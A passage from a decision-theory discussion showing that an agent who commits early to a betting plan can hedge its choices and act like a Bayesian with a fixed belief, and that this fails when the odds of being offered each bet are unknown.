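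0.9 × 1/9 × (110p − 50) + 0.1 × (60 − 110p) = 1 cent,

whatever p is. A Bayesian who set p at 5/11 would also be content with this plan. The earlier an agent commits, the more of its later choices it can use to hedge one another, and the more its behavior resembles that of a Bayesian with one fixed belief.

This works only if the agent knows how likely it is to be offered each bet. If the chance of being offered the heads bet could be anything from 0 to 1, the worst case for any plan that sometimes accepts is that the agent is offered only a losing bet. The agent then refuses both bets, however early it commits to a plan.
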